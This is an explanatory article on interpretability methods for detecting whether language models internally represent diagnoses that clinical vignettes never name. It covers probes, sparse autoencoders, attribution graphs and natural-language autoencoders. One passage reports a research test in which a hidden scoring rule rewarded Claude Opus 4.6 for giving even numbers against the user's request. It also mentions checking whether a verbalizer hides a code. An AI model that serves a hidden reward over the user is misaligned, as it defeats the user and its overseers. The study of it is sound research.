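# Whether language models internally represent diagnoses inferred from clinical features

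## What would it mean for a language model to hold a diagnosis it has not named?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. People ask them medical questions, which often describe an illness without naming it. Some researchers who study the inner workings of these models have asked whether a model that reads such a description forms an internal representation of the disease. An unnamed diagnosis is a medical condition that the model represents internally although its name has not yet appeared in the text.

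Suppose a model is given a description of a 38-year-old man who has felt tired for months, has lost weight and gets dizzy when he stands up. His skin has darkened although it is winter. His blood sodium is low and his potassium is high. The text breaks off at "It would also be worth asking whether he craves", and the model continues with "salt". A doctor would find that apt because the findings fit Addison's disease, and salt craving is one of its symptoms. In Addison's disease, the adrenal glands make too little of the hormones that help the body hold on to sodium. Neither the description nor the model's continuation names the disease.

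Perhaps the findings together activated a representation of Addison's disease in the model, and this brought up salt craving. Or perhaps the model didn't represent the disease at all and had learned a direct link from ordinary writing, where "sodium" and "craves" both appear near "salt". *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) draws the same distinction between an indirect route through the disease and a direct route from the words of the prompt to the answer. Only the indirect route requires any grasp of how the symptoms and the disease are related.

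We cannot determine from the answer which route the model took, because both routes end in the same word. A long record of good answers is not enough to determine this either. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor asking a model about an unusual patient. The doctor knows that the model scores 95% on a test of diagnosis, but they point out that it could have reached that score largely through superficial cues, which one would expect to fail for such a patient.

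A more general version of this problem is that a look-up table, a stored list that pairs each input with an output, can reproduce any finite set of answers (Yetman, 2025, *Representation in large language models*). But a table cannot go beyond its entries, so a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12. Correct answers to unfamiliar inputs are therefore some evidence that a model is not just using a table. Yetman's example is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Its training data left out a quarter of the possible games, but it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on games from the full range. Yetman thinks results like this make the look-up table explanation very implausible, but does not treat them as proof of a representation. The test is harder to run in medicine because it is difficult to know which combinations of symptoms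 were in a large model's training data.

The two routes can also operate together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model correctly supplied "Austin", and the researchers found both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. An answer about a patient could likewise come both through an unnamed diagnosis and directly from the clinical features.

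### What is inside the model

A model first splits its text into tokens, which can be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Within a layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron processes the result. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the numbers for "bat" may at first fit both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal meaning once attention brings in "baseball" from earlier in the text.

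An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Each layer reads from a running activation, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Queloz and Beckmann compare the residual stream to the table in a jury room, where a new panel of jurors each morning reads the notes on the table and adds more. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

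For the man with the darkened skin, "craves" is a natural token to examine because, by the middle layers, its activation may contain information from "tired", "darkened", "sodium" and other earlier words. In models of this kind, the activation at a token depends only on the text up to that point. If the model writes "Addison's disease" two sentences later, the name cannot have affected the measurement.

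To find how a list of numbers could represent a disease, researchers usually treat the list as a point in a space with many dimensions and look for directions in that space. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a direction of length one, then the product *h · v* (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) measures how far the activation extends along that direction. A feature is a direction, or a unit in the model, that responds to one recognisable concept. A well-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to references to the bridge in different languages and wordings. When researchers pushed a model's activations further along that direction, the model constantly brought up the bridge. A feature for Addison's disease would be a direction along which activations extend far when the case points to that disease and hardly at all otherwise.

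This picture often holds, but it has exceptions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list several, including days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They argue that a claim about a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the layer, the dataset and the exact definition of the feature. The Othello model shows how much the definition matters. Simple classifiers trained on its activations reached only 62–75% accuracy when the labels were "black" and "white", but 99% when the labels were "my piece" and "your piece". A search for Addison's disease could fail for the same reason if the model sorted patients by a category that no medical textbook uses.

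### How a doctor gets from findings to a disease

Doctors usually condense the history, examination and test results into a short statement of the problem before settling on a single disease. An example is months of fatigue and weight loss, darkened skin, and low sodium with high potassium. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a scheme for grading the written answers of language models, has a separate item for this step, called problem representation. Under that item, a good statement of the problem stays provisional while important uncertainty remains.

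The doctor next lists the diseases that could explain the findings. This list is the core of differential diagnosis, the method of telling a disease apart from others that look like it. Low sodium with high potassium also occurs in kidney failure and in people who take certain blood-pressure drugs. Darkened skin fits Addison's disease, but it also fits haemochromatosis, in which iron builds up in the body. The doctor weighs these candidates, keeps considering any that could kill quickly, and then picks the question or test that best separates them. Here, a morning blood test for the hormone cortisol would be a sensible choice.

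A model that did something similar might hold several diagnoses at different strengths, and the one that shaped its next word might not be the one it would name if asked. Lindsey and colleagues found features for rival conditions when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a case of suspected preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy.

### Three claims of rising strength

The claim that a model "has" a diagnosis may mean that the disease can be decoded from the model's activations, that the model represents the disease the same way it does when the text names it, or that the model uses the disease to produce its answer. People often conflate these three claims, but each needs different evidence.

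Decodable means that a separate classifier can recover the disease from the activations, whether or not the model makes any use of it. To show this, researchers train the classifier on activations from many cases and test it on cases that it has not seen, with the disease's name absent from the text. Yetman puts the underlying idea in terms of mutual information. For an internal state *R* and a feature *z*,

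*I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)*,

where *H(z)* is the uncertainty about *z* and *H(z | R)* is the uncertainty that remains once one knows *R*. If half of the patients in a dataset have Addison's disease, the uncertainty is one bit. An activation that identified every one of them would remove all of it, and an unrelated activation would remove none.

This test is easy to pass because the symptoms in the text already carry information about the disease. A layer that only kept a good record of the words could pass. Yetman compares this to a map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink available at the printing works, though nobody uses that information to navigate. For the same reason, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, classes this kind of test as a way to find where information is in a model, not what causes the output.

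A stronger claim is that the description of the patient puts the model into much the same state as the words "Addison's disease" would. To support this, researchers need to show that the activations from the description are closer to those from the correct name than to those from the names of similar diseases. Without that comparison, the match could come from a general resemblance between any two medical texts.

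Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, ran a test of this kind outside medicine, using 200 everyday nouns and three small open models. Each model received a description of an object without its name. At every layer, Cárdenas Piepereit compared the resulting activation with the one produced by the object's name, and checked how the right name ranked against ten control names. The right name ranked above chance for all three models and all three types of description. Copying the description's activations into a prompt that contained no real description also made the model more likely to produce the name. This effect was clear when the copy covered every token of the description, which is close to giving the model the description itself, but weak when it covered a single token at a middle layer. Another method, in which the model puts the hidden activation into words, performed near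 chance. This is decent evidence that a description can evoke something tied to an absent name, at least for ordinary objects in small models, but the methods' results differ too much to support strong conclusions about diseases.

The strongest claim is that the model's representation of the disease helps cause its answer. Observation can't establish this, so researchers have to change the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes as the supposed content predicts. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The medical equivalent would be to replace the model's representation of Addison's disease with one of kidney failure, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the output now includes a question about a symptom of kidney failure. The experiment shows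 very little if any disturbance of the same size has the same effect.

The claims are ordered by how much people usually want to conclude from them, which is not a strictly logical order. For example, a model could use an internal state that is specific to Addison's disease but quite different from the state that the name produces.

Philosophers have proposed different criteria for what counts as a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Yetman keeps similar conditions on information and use but drops the one on error, because whether a behaviour succeeds depends on more than the representation behind it. Someone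 with an accurate map can still get lost by holding it upside down. Yetman also objects to tying a representation to one task. A map of Toronto should help with any journey in the city, and by the same logic a representation of Addison's disease should affect which treatments and blood tests the model suggests, as well as which question it asks next. This broader requirement seems right for clinical purposes, but Harding's condition on error should also be kept, because doctors most want explanations for cases in which the model settled on the wrong disease.

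A classifier can decode a category of illness from a language model's activations even at depths where changing those activations barely affects the model's answers. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for 17 broad categories of illness in the activations of eleven open models as these read hospital discharge notes. Classifiers could decode the categories about equally well at almost every depth. The researchers then pushed the activations along the direction for a category. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the resulting swing in the model's answers reached 0.283 in a band of later layers, compared with 0.022 at other depths where a classifier could read the category essentially as well. Training classifiers alone would not have revealed this thirteenfold difference.

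### Which disease, how urgent, and whether an answer is right

Studies also look for different kinds of medical information inside language models. Only one kind, the identity of the disease, is strictly an unnamed diagnosis, and even then the categories can be too broad. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use 17 categories taken from the chapters of a standard billing code, which puts Addison's disease in the same category as diabetes and obesity. Discharge notes also often state the diagnosis outright. A model could therefore do well on this task without inferring any particular disease.

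Other studies measure urgency. *Triage* means deciding how soon a patient needs care, which is a different task from naming the disease. The same disease can vary in urgency, since a man with Addison's disease may be stable on his tablets or in an adrenal crisis that could kill him. An adrenal crisis and a heart attack are both emergencies but have little else in common. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) uses 60 cases in which the patient asks how soon to follow up. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) uses 400 cases that physicians had sorted into hazardous and benign. Classifiers trained on the activations of the model Qwen 2.5 7B separated the two groups with an AUROC of up to 0.982, which means that a random hazardous case scored above a random benign one about 98 times in 100. The classifiers could reach this score even if the model represented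 only how dangerous a case sounds and nothing about its cause.

The remaining target for a classifier is whether a proposed answer is correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) rewrites 500 textbook questions into 4,000 variants, some in patients' language and some in the style of clinical notes, each with a right or wrong answer attached. The classifier then predicts from the model's activations whether the attached answer is right. If the question asks for a disease, the text already names the proposed one, so the classifier does not have to detect an unnamed diagnosis. It might flag a wrong dose as readily as a wrong disease, and its success does not show whether the model represented any disease before processing the proposed answer.

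## How can researchers detect a condition that the text never mentions?

All of the methods below start by running a model on a patient description that leaves out the disease's name and saving the activations. A linear probe needs labelled cases and a disease to look for, whereas some other methods can reveal a disease the researchers hadn't considered. To find out whether the model uses a representation they have found, researchers then have to intervene on it.

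### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. To look for Addison's disease, they collect many descriptions of patients and label each one 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise. They save the activation *h* at one layer and one token of each description. The probe then computes

*p = σ(w · h + b)*,

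where *w* is a list of weights as long as *h*, *b* is a single number, and *σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The output *p* is an estimated probability that the patient has Addison's disease. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is close to the labels. It usually also penalises large weights, because an activation contains thousands of numbers and a medical study may have only a few dozen patients.

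Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *h* = (1.2, 0.4), and training the probe had produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. Then *w · h* + *b* = 2 × 1.2 − 1 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and *σ*(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so the probe's estimated probability of Addison's disease is about 82%.

A simpler version is the difference-of-means probe. Researchers average the model's activations for patients with the disease and subtract the average for the other patients to get a direction *v*. If the averages are (1.5, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.7), then *v* = (1, −0.5). The patient above scores *v · h* = 1.0. This is higher than the score of the point halfway between the two averages, 0.775, so this probe also classifies the patient as having Addison's disease.

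In this example *v* and *w* point the same way, but in real data they often don't. A trained probe can put weight on numbers that have nothing to do with the disease if they help to cancel out noise elsewhere. A probe can therefore be accurate even though its weights are a bad guide to how the model represents the disease. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make a related point about why the weights that detect a concept may represent it poorly.

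Researchers also have to choose a token and a layer. The last token of the description is a common choice because only its activation can draw on all of the findings. Researchers can also take the largest value of each number in the activation across all the tokens, which helps if the relevant information appears briefly in the middle of the text. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* uses both approaches to look for urgency, with one set of probes for the whole description and another for the single token just before the answer. To choose a layer, researchers usually train probes at several depths and compare them. They should make this choice using different patients from those in the final test, because the highest of many scores will be partly due to luck.

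The usual measure of success is AUROC, which is how often a patient with the condition scores higher than a patient without it. Suppose three patients with Addison's disease score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient with the disease scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. But a clinic that acted on every score above 0.5 would miss one of the three patients with the disease and raise one false alarm. AUROC measures how well a probe ranks patients, so it doesn't measure how many a particular cut-off would miss.

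With small datasets, researchers can train a probe on all cases but one, test it on the remaining case, and repeat this for every case. The triage study did this with its 60 vignettes. It also shuffled the labels 1,000 times and retrained the probe each time, which shows how often a probe would score as high as the original by chance.

A probe's high AUROC on new patients supports the claim that the disease can be decoded from the model's activations. If researchers train the probe on texts that name the disease and it still works on descriptions that don't, that is some evidence that the name and the description put the model into a similar state. Neither result shows that the model uses this information to answer. A probe may also succeed by detecting the wording, so researchers need separate controls to rule that out.

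### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It takes the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's activation into next-token probabilities, and applies it to an activation from an earlier layer. As Keller and Eisenmann describe, this step first gives every token in the vocabulary a score. If *h* is the earlier activation, after the model's usual rescaling, and *u* is the output direction for a token, the token's score is

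*score = u · h*.

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary. Researchers can compare the rank of "Addison" with the ranks of similar diseases' names. If "Addison" ranks high when the model is about to write "salt", this suggests that the description has moved the activation towards the disease's name. If the model is about to write "Addison" anyway, a high rank may only reflect an early version of the next-word prediction.

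A low rank is much less informative than a high one, because the final layer predicts the next token and a disease can affect that prediction without being a good next token. In the preeclampsia case, Lindsey and colleagues found active preeclampsia features in Claude 3.5 Haiku while its two most likely continuations were "visual disturbances" and "proteinuria" (protein in the urine). A tokenizer may also split a long disease name like "preeclampsia" into pieces, and the first piece could begin hundreds of other words. Middle layers may store information in a form that the final step can't read, so some versions of the lens train a small correction for each layer.

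### Sparse autoencoders

A probe for Addison's disease can't reveal that the model is representing kidney failure instead. To find out which concepts an activation contains without choosing them beforehand, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. They can't read the concepts directly from the individual numbers in the activation, because models represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, and each number tends to respond to several unrelated things.

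A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is, and its decoder uses these values to rebuild the activation:

*z = f(E h + b₁)*

*ĥ = D z + b₂*

Here *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b₁* and *b₂* are lists of constants, and *f* sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of *D* is the direction that the feature adds to the activation. Training minimises

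*‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)*.

The first part penalises poor reconstructions. The second, the sparsity penalty, discourages the use of many features at once, and *λ* sets its strength. Some versions penalise the number of active features, and others keep only the *K* strongest.

The triage study used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma 3 4B, a model whose activations have 2,560 numbers. For Qwen3-8B it used a dictionary of 65,536 features, of which only 100 could be active at a time. The reconstruction error was about 14% for Gemma and 34% for Qwen. A researcher who looks only at the features would miss any information that the reconstruction leaves out.

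Training produces features without names. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common. A language model can do the same by comparing texts that activate the feature with texts that don't. Researchers can then test the label by checking whether it predicts which new texts activate the feature. Jørgensen and Hansen instead use texts that people have already tagged by topic. A feature scores well for a tag if it is active on most texts with that tag and on few others. By that standard, a feature that responds to every hormone disorder would be too broad to be labeled "Addison's disease".

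Lindsey and colleagues labeled a group of features "preeclampsia". Some are most active on the word itself, some on discussions of the condition's symptoms, and some on any text about the condition. The features that respond to the word are the best evidence of an unnamed diagnosis, because they were also active on a description that didn't contain the word. The symptom features are weaker evidence, since they could be active whether or not the model has inferred the diagnosis.

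A feature's label can also be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that they first took to represent sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the error by testing every two-digit addition, but nobody can test every possible patient. They also found that a concept may be split among several features. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed twelve prompts with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all twelve. A disease could be split in the same way, for example into one feature for textbook cases and another for patients' own accounts.

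If researchers already know which disease they are looking for, a plain probe on the model's activations is usually the better tool. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers did no better with sparse autoencoder features than with the original activations. This makes sense because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations. Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that researchers could not have specified. In medicine, that could include an unexpected disease or a category that doctors don't use.

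### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active at one point in a model, but not how they affect one another. Transcoders, a related kind of network, make these effects easier to trace. A transcoder receives the same input as a multilayer perceptron and learns to predict the perceptron's output using only a few active features. Researchers can then replace the perceptron with the transcoder. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) introduced a way to use transcoders to trace the effects of features through a model's multilayer perceptrons.

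Ameisen and colleagues use a version in which a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. At layer *ℓ*, the features and the predicted output are

*a_ℓ = f(E_ℓ h_ℓ)*

*ŷ_ℓ = D_(1→ℓ) a_1 + D_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + D_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ*.

Training a transcoder penalises both prediction errors and the use of many features. Replacing a model's perceptrons with transcoders produces a "replacement model". The best replacement model for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

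That match is too poor for a close study of a single answer, so the researchers make two adjustments for each prompt. They add back the transcoders' errors as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, to those of the original model. The adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but may compute it differently.

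The researchers can now draw an attribution graph, which maps how features activated one another on the way to one output token. The strength of the link from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A = a_s × w*,

where *a_s* is the activation of *s* and *w* is the weight between the two features in the adjusted model. Suppose a feature for darkened skin has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature for Addison's disease. It contributes 1.5. If low sodium contributes 0.8 and a feature for a recent beach holiday contributes −0.3, the total input is 2.0, and the Addison's feature becomes active if this is above its threshold.

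A full graph can have millions of links, so researchers remove the parts that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand. In the finished graph, an indirect route to "salt" would run from the findings through Addison's disease, and a direct route would start at "sodium".

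An attribution graph is a hypothesis about how the model uses a disease, and it can be wrong or incomplete. The graph treats attention patterns as fixed, so it can't explain why the model drew on one part of the text rather than another. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice history question, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" but did not show how the model knew that option B was correct. This is a serious limitation in medicine, where many test questions are multiple-choice. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so a candidate diagnosis that the model suppressed may not appear at all.

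Attribution graphs can also make an indirect route look direct, because a transcoder that can write to all later layers tends to shorten chains of features. In one example about the capital of Denmark, features for Copenhagen and Denmark activated each other repeatedly in a graph from single-layer transcoders, but not in the cross-layer version. A short path through an attribution graph is therefore weak evidence of a short path in the original model.

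Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful cases. Researchers outside Anthropic can make similar graphs for some smaller models. According to the interpretability site Neuronpedia, participants in an Anthropic fellowship programme have released a library that supports models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

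### Natural-language autoencoders

The logit lens can return only tokens, and a sparse autoencoder can return only features from its dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

Their system has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor receives only these passages and tries to reproduce the activation. If *z* is the description and *R(z)* is the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

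*‖h − R(z)‖²*.

The verbalizer learns by trial and error and gets a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is to the original activation. The researchers report that reconstructions on three Claude models captured 0.6 to 0.8 of the variation in activations, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. They are in English because the researchers first train the verbalizer on text summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, and a penalty later keeps it close to that style. For the summaries, the researchers asked Claude to work out what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each text. The verbalizer therefore starts by imitating another model's guesses, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

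Paraphrasing the verbalizer's descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the verbalizer probably wasn't hiding a code in the exact wording. On average, removing true claims about the text worsened the reconstructions more than removing false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

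The most informative check was to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In one test, a hidden scoring rule rewarded Claude Opus 4.6 for giving an even number when the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random direction. In another test, they changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", which worked only about half the time.

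Even so, the descriptions contain many false claims, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions were more often right about the broad theme than about the details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentioned. If the same holds in medicine, researchers should trust a mention of a hormone disorder more than a mention of Addison's disease, even though the specific diagnosis is what they are trying to detect.

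A deeper problem is that the verbalizer is itself a language model with medical knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise that it could make inferences beyond what the activation contains. For example, an activation might represent only tiredness, dark skin and low sodium, and the verbalizer might infer Addison's disease from them. A reader of the description would then wrongly credit the original model with the diagnosis.

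Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. For example, the reconstructor could learn to turn the words "Addison's disease" into the typical activation for low sodium with high potassium, and the reconstruction would score well even if the model had never represented the disease. They also think the editing experiments show that a state affects the model's choice but not what that state is. Their objection seems right about the reconstruction score. It is weaker when an edit produces a specific predicted change, particularly if edits about similar diseases produce different changes.

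There is also evidence that the descriptions can reveal information that a model doesn't give when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Extra training to reward true claims reduced false ones, but too much made the descriptions vague. Longer ordinary training also worsened some results, including for the period of a book, even as the reconstructions kept improving.

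An activation oracle is a similar tool that answers questions about an activation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that these oracles are trained on questions with known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said. A researcher can ask an oracle directly about a particular disease, but the question itself may suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by about ten percentage points.

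### Interventions

Researchers mainly intervene by inhibition, activation patching and steering.

Inhibition weakens a feature or removes it. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers change the feature's strength from *z* to a new value *z′*, rebuild the activation, and add back the part that the autoencoder had failed to capture. The net effect is

*h′ = h + (z′ − z) d*,

where *d* is the feature's direction. Setting *z′* to zero removes the feature. Ameisen and colleagues usually go further and set it to the opposite of its original value. If inhibiting Addison's disease makes "salt" less likely and leaves unrelated predictions alone, the feature probably contributed to the answer. A strong push can also put the model into a state that it would never reach on a real text. In some of their non-medical experiments, Lindsey and colleagues needed pushes much larger than the features' normal activations,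 and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. Researchers could run the model on descriptions of a patient with Addison's disease and a similar patient with kidney failure, ending both texts with "It would also be worth asking whether he craves". They could then copy the activation at one layer and token from the kidney patient's run into the Addison's run. Suppose the model gives "salt" a probability of 60% for the Addison's patient and 5% for the kidney patient, and the patch lowers the Addison's figure to 16%. The patch has removed 44 of the 55 percentage points between the two patients, or 80% of the difference.

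A patch carries over everything in the activation, including the patient's age and the wording of the test results, so the two texts should differ as little as possible. Even then, the patch may transfer a finding rather than the disease. The choice of layer also matters. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation for the planned rhyme outright, Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour didn't change. The same kind of replacement consistently worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier work had located the plan.

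Steering adds a chosen direction *v* to the activation:

*h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖*,

where *α* sets the size of the push relative to the activation. The direction can come from a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder feature or an edited description. Researchers can push towards Addison's disease in a patient who doesn't have it and check whether the model starts to ask about salt craving. This shows that the direction can affect the answer. It doesn't show that the model was relying on that direction before the push.

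Researchers also have to measure changes in the model's output, not just in the probe's estimate. In the two-number example, moving the activation one unit against *w* lowers the probe's estimate from 0.82 to 0.32. This would happen even if the model ignored that direction, because the estimate is calculated from *w*. A similar problem affects some feature experiments. Lindsey and colleagues hold the activations before a certain layer at their changed values, so some of the effects on features up to that layer match the graph automatically. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

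Any large disturbance can change a model's answer, so the standard control is to push the activation equally far in random directions and check that this has less effect. This is a useful minimum but fairly easy to pass. Lee and colleagues note that random directions are nearly at right angles to one another in a space with so many dimensions, so a random push will hardly affect any particular medical concept. A better control adds a push of the same size towards a similar disease. If pushes towards Addison's disease and kidney failure both make the model ask about salt, the Addison's direction may represent something as general as "abnormal blood test".

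An intervention that doesn't change the model's answer is hard to interpret. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, or the model may have reached the same answer another way. If the model links "sodium" to "salt" directly as well as through Addison's disease, inhibiting its representation of the disease might change very little, even though the model normally uses that representation.

The table sets out what each method can show and how it most often misleads.

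| Method | What it can show | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | The disease is decodable from the activations | The probe relies on symptoms or wording, or on information that the model doesn't use |
| Logit lens | The activation points towards the disease's name | The name ranks low because it isn't a likely next word or spans several tokens |
| Sparse autoencoder | The same feature is active for the description and the name | The label is wrong, or the disease is spread over several features or missing from the dictionary |
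| Attribution graph | A possible route from the findings through the disease to the answer | The graph leaves out attention and suppressed features, or shortens the real route |
| Natural-language autoencoder | A disease that researchers had not thought to look for | The verbalizer invents details or makes the diagnosis itself |
| Inhibition | The answer depends on a feature | Another route hides the effect, or an extreme push disrupts the model |
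| Activation patching | The activation at one layer and token carries what changes the answer | The patch transfers symptoms or wording along with the disease |
| Steering | A direction can push the answer towards the disease | A push towards another disease has the same effect, or the model didn't originally use the direction |

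## What did tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku show about diseases the prompt never named?

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published attribution graphs for four imaginary patients. They described each patient to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, without naming the disease, and had it choose one more thing to ask about. The graphs show which of the model's internal features led to its choice. The researchers studied the first patient in the most depth and reported an intervention only for her.

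### A pregnant patient with high blood pressure

The first patient is 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and blood tests show mildly raised liver enzymes, a sign of liver irritation or damage. The prompt ends mid-sentence, just before naming the one other symptom worth asking about. The model's most likely answer was "visual disturbances", and the next most likely was "proteinuria".

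A doctor would suspect preeclampsia, a disorder that causes high blood pressure in the second half of pregnancy and often damages the kidneys, liver or other organs. It complicates 2–8% of pregnancies worldwide, according to *Validated Synthetic Patient Generation for Small Longitudinal Cohorts* (2026), and *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models Versus Clinicians in Severe Preeclampsia* lists it among the leading causes of illness and death in mothers and babies around the time of birth. Preeclampsia can cause pain in the upper right abdomen when it affects the liver. Both of the model's answers also fit the diagnosis, because preeclampsia can cause blurred vision or flashing lights when it affects the brain or eyes, and protein leaks into the urine if it damages the kidneys.

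The main alternatives are disorders of the gallbladder and the ducts that carry bile from the liver to the gut. In cholecystitis, the gallbladder becomes inflamed, usually because a gallstone blocks its outlet. In cholestasis, bile flows too slowly and builds up in the liver, which sometimes happens in late pregnancy. These disorders could explain the patient's pain, nausea and liver tests, but not normally her blood pressure.

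Khosravi's *Beyond Explainability* describes the published attribution graph from a radiologist's point of view. The words about 30 weeks of gestation activate features for pregnancy, "162/98 mmHg" activates features for high blood pressure, and "elevated liver enzymes" activates features for liver conditions. Together these activate a group of features for preeclampsia, which in turn activates features for visual problems, protein in the urine, swelling, pain in the upper middle abdomen, and bleeding. The first two correspond to the model's two most likely answers.

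Features for biliary disorders were active at the same time, so the model represented at least two candidate diagnoses. Lindsey and colleagues report that many other medical features were also active, including some not obviously relevant to the case. Their diagram shows what they consider the critical path to the answer and leaves out most of the rest.

Pregnancy was by far the strongest input to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver findings had weaker effects. The importance of pregnancy makes some sense, because preeclampsia occurs only in women who are pregnant or have recently given birth. But most pregnant women don't have preeclampsia, and this patient differs from them mainly in her blood pressure. Perhaps the model gave pregnancy so much weight because nearly every text about preeclampsia is also about pregnancy.

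The published experiment changed the model's features but kept the patient the same, so it can't show whether the model combines the findings roughly as a doctor does or relies on a cruder association. One way to test this would be to give the model the same patient with a blood pressure of 118/74. If it combines the findings as a doctor does, its preeclampsia features should become much weaker and its biliary features should have more influence on the answer. A cruder association would keep the preeclampsia features strongly active because the patient is still pregnant and has abdominal pain.

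### Why the written word matters

The main evidence that the model represented preeclampsia itself is that the features that respond most strongly to the word "preeclampsia" were active even though the word isn't in the prompt. A feature that only detected the spelling would have stayed inactive. A feature for high blood pressure would have been active, but it would also be active for many patients without preeclampsia.

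This overlap supports the claim that the description put the model into a state similar to the one the name produces. Lindsey and colleagues write cautiously that the model was "apparently using similar internal machinery". It is hard to say how similar the states are without comparing responses to the names of neighbouring conditions. A feature that responds most strongly to "preeclampsia" may also respond to "gestational hypertension", which is high blood pressure in pregnancy without the organ damage.

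Right after answering "visual disturbances", the model explained that the presentation "strongly suggests preeclampsia". Some of the preeclampsia features may have been active partly because the model was about to write the word. The diagnosis was still unnamed when the activations were measured, but the case shows a model representing a disease shortly before naming it. It provides little evidence about whether models represent diagnoses they never mention.

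### Inhibiting the preeclampsia features

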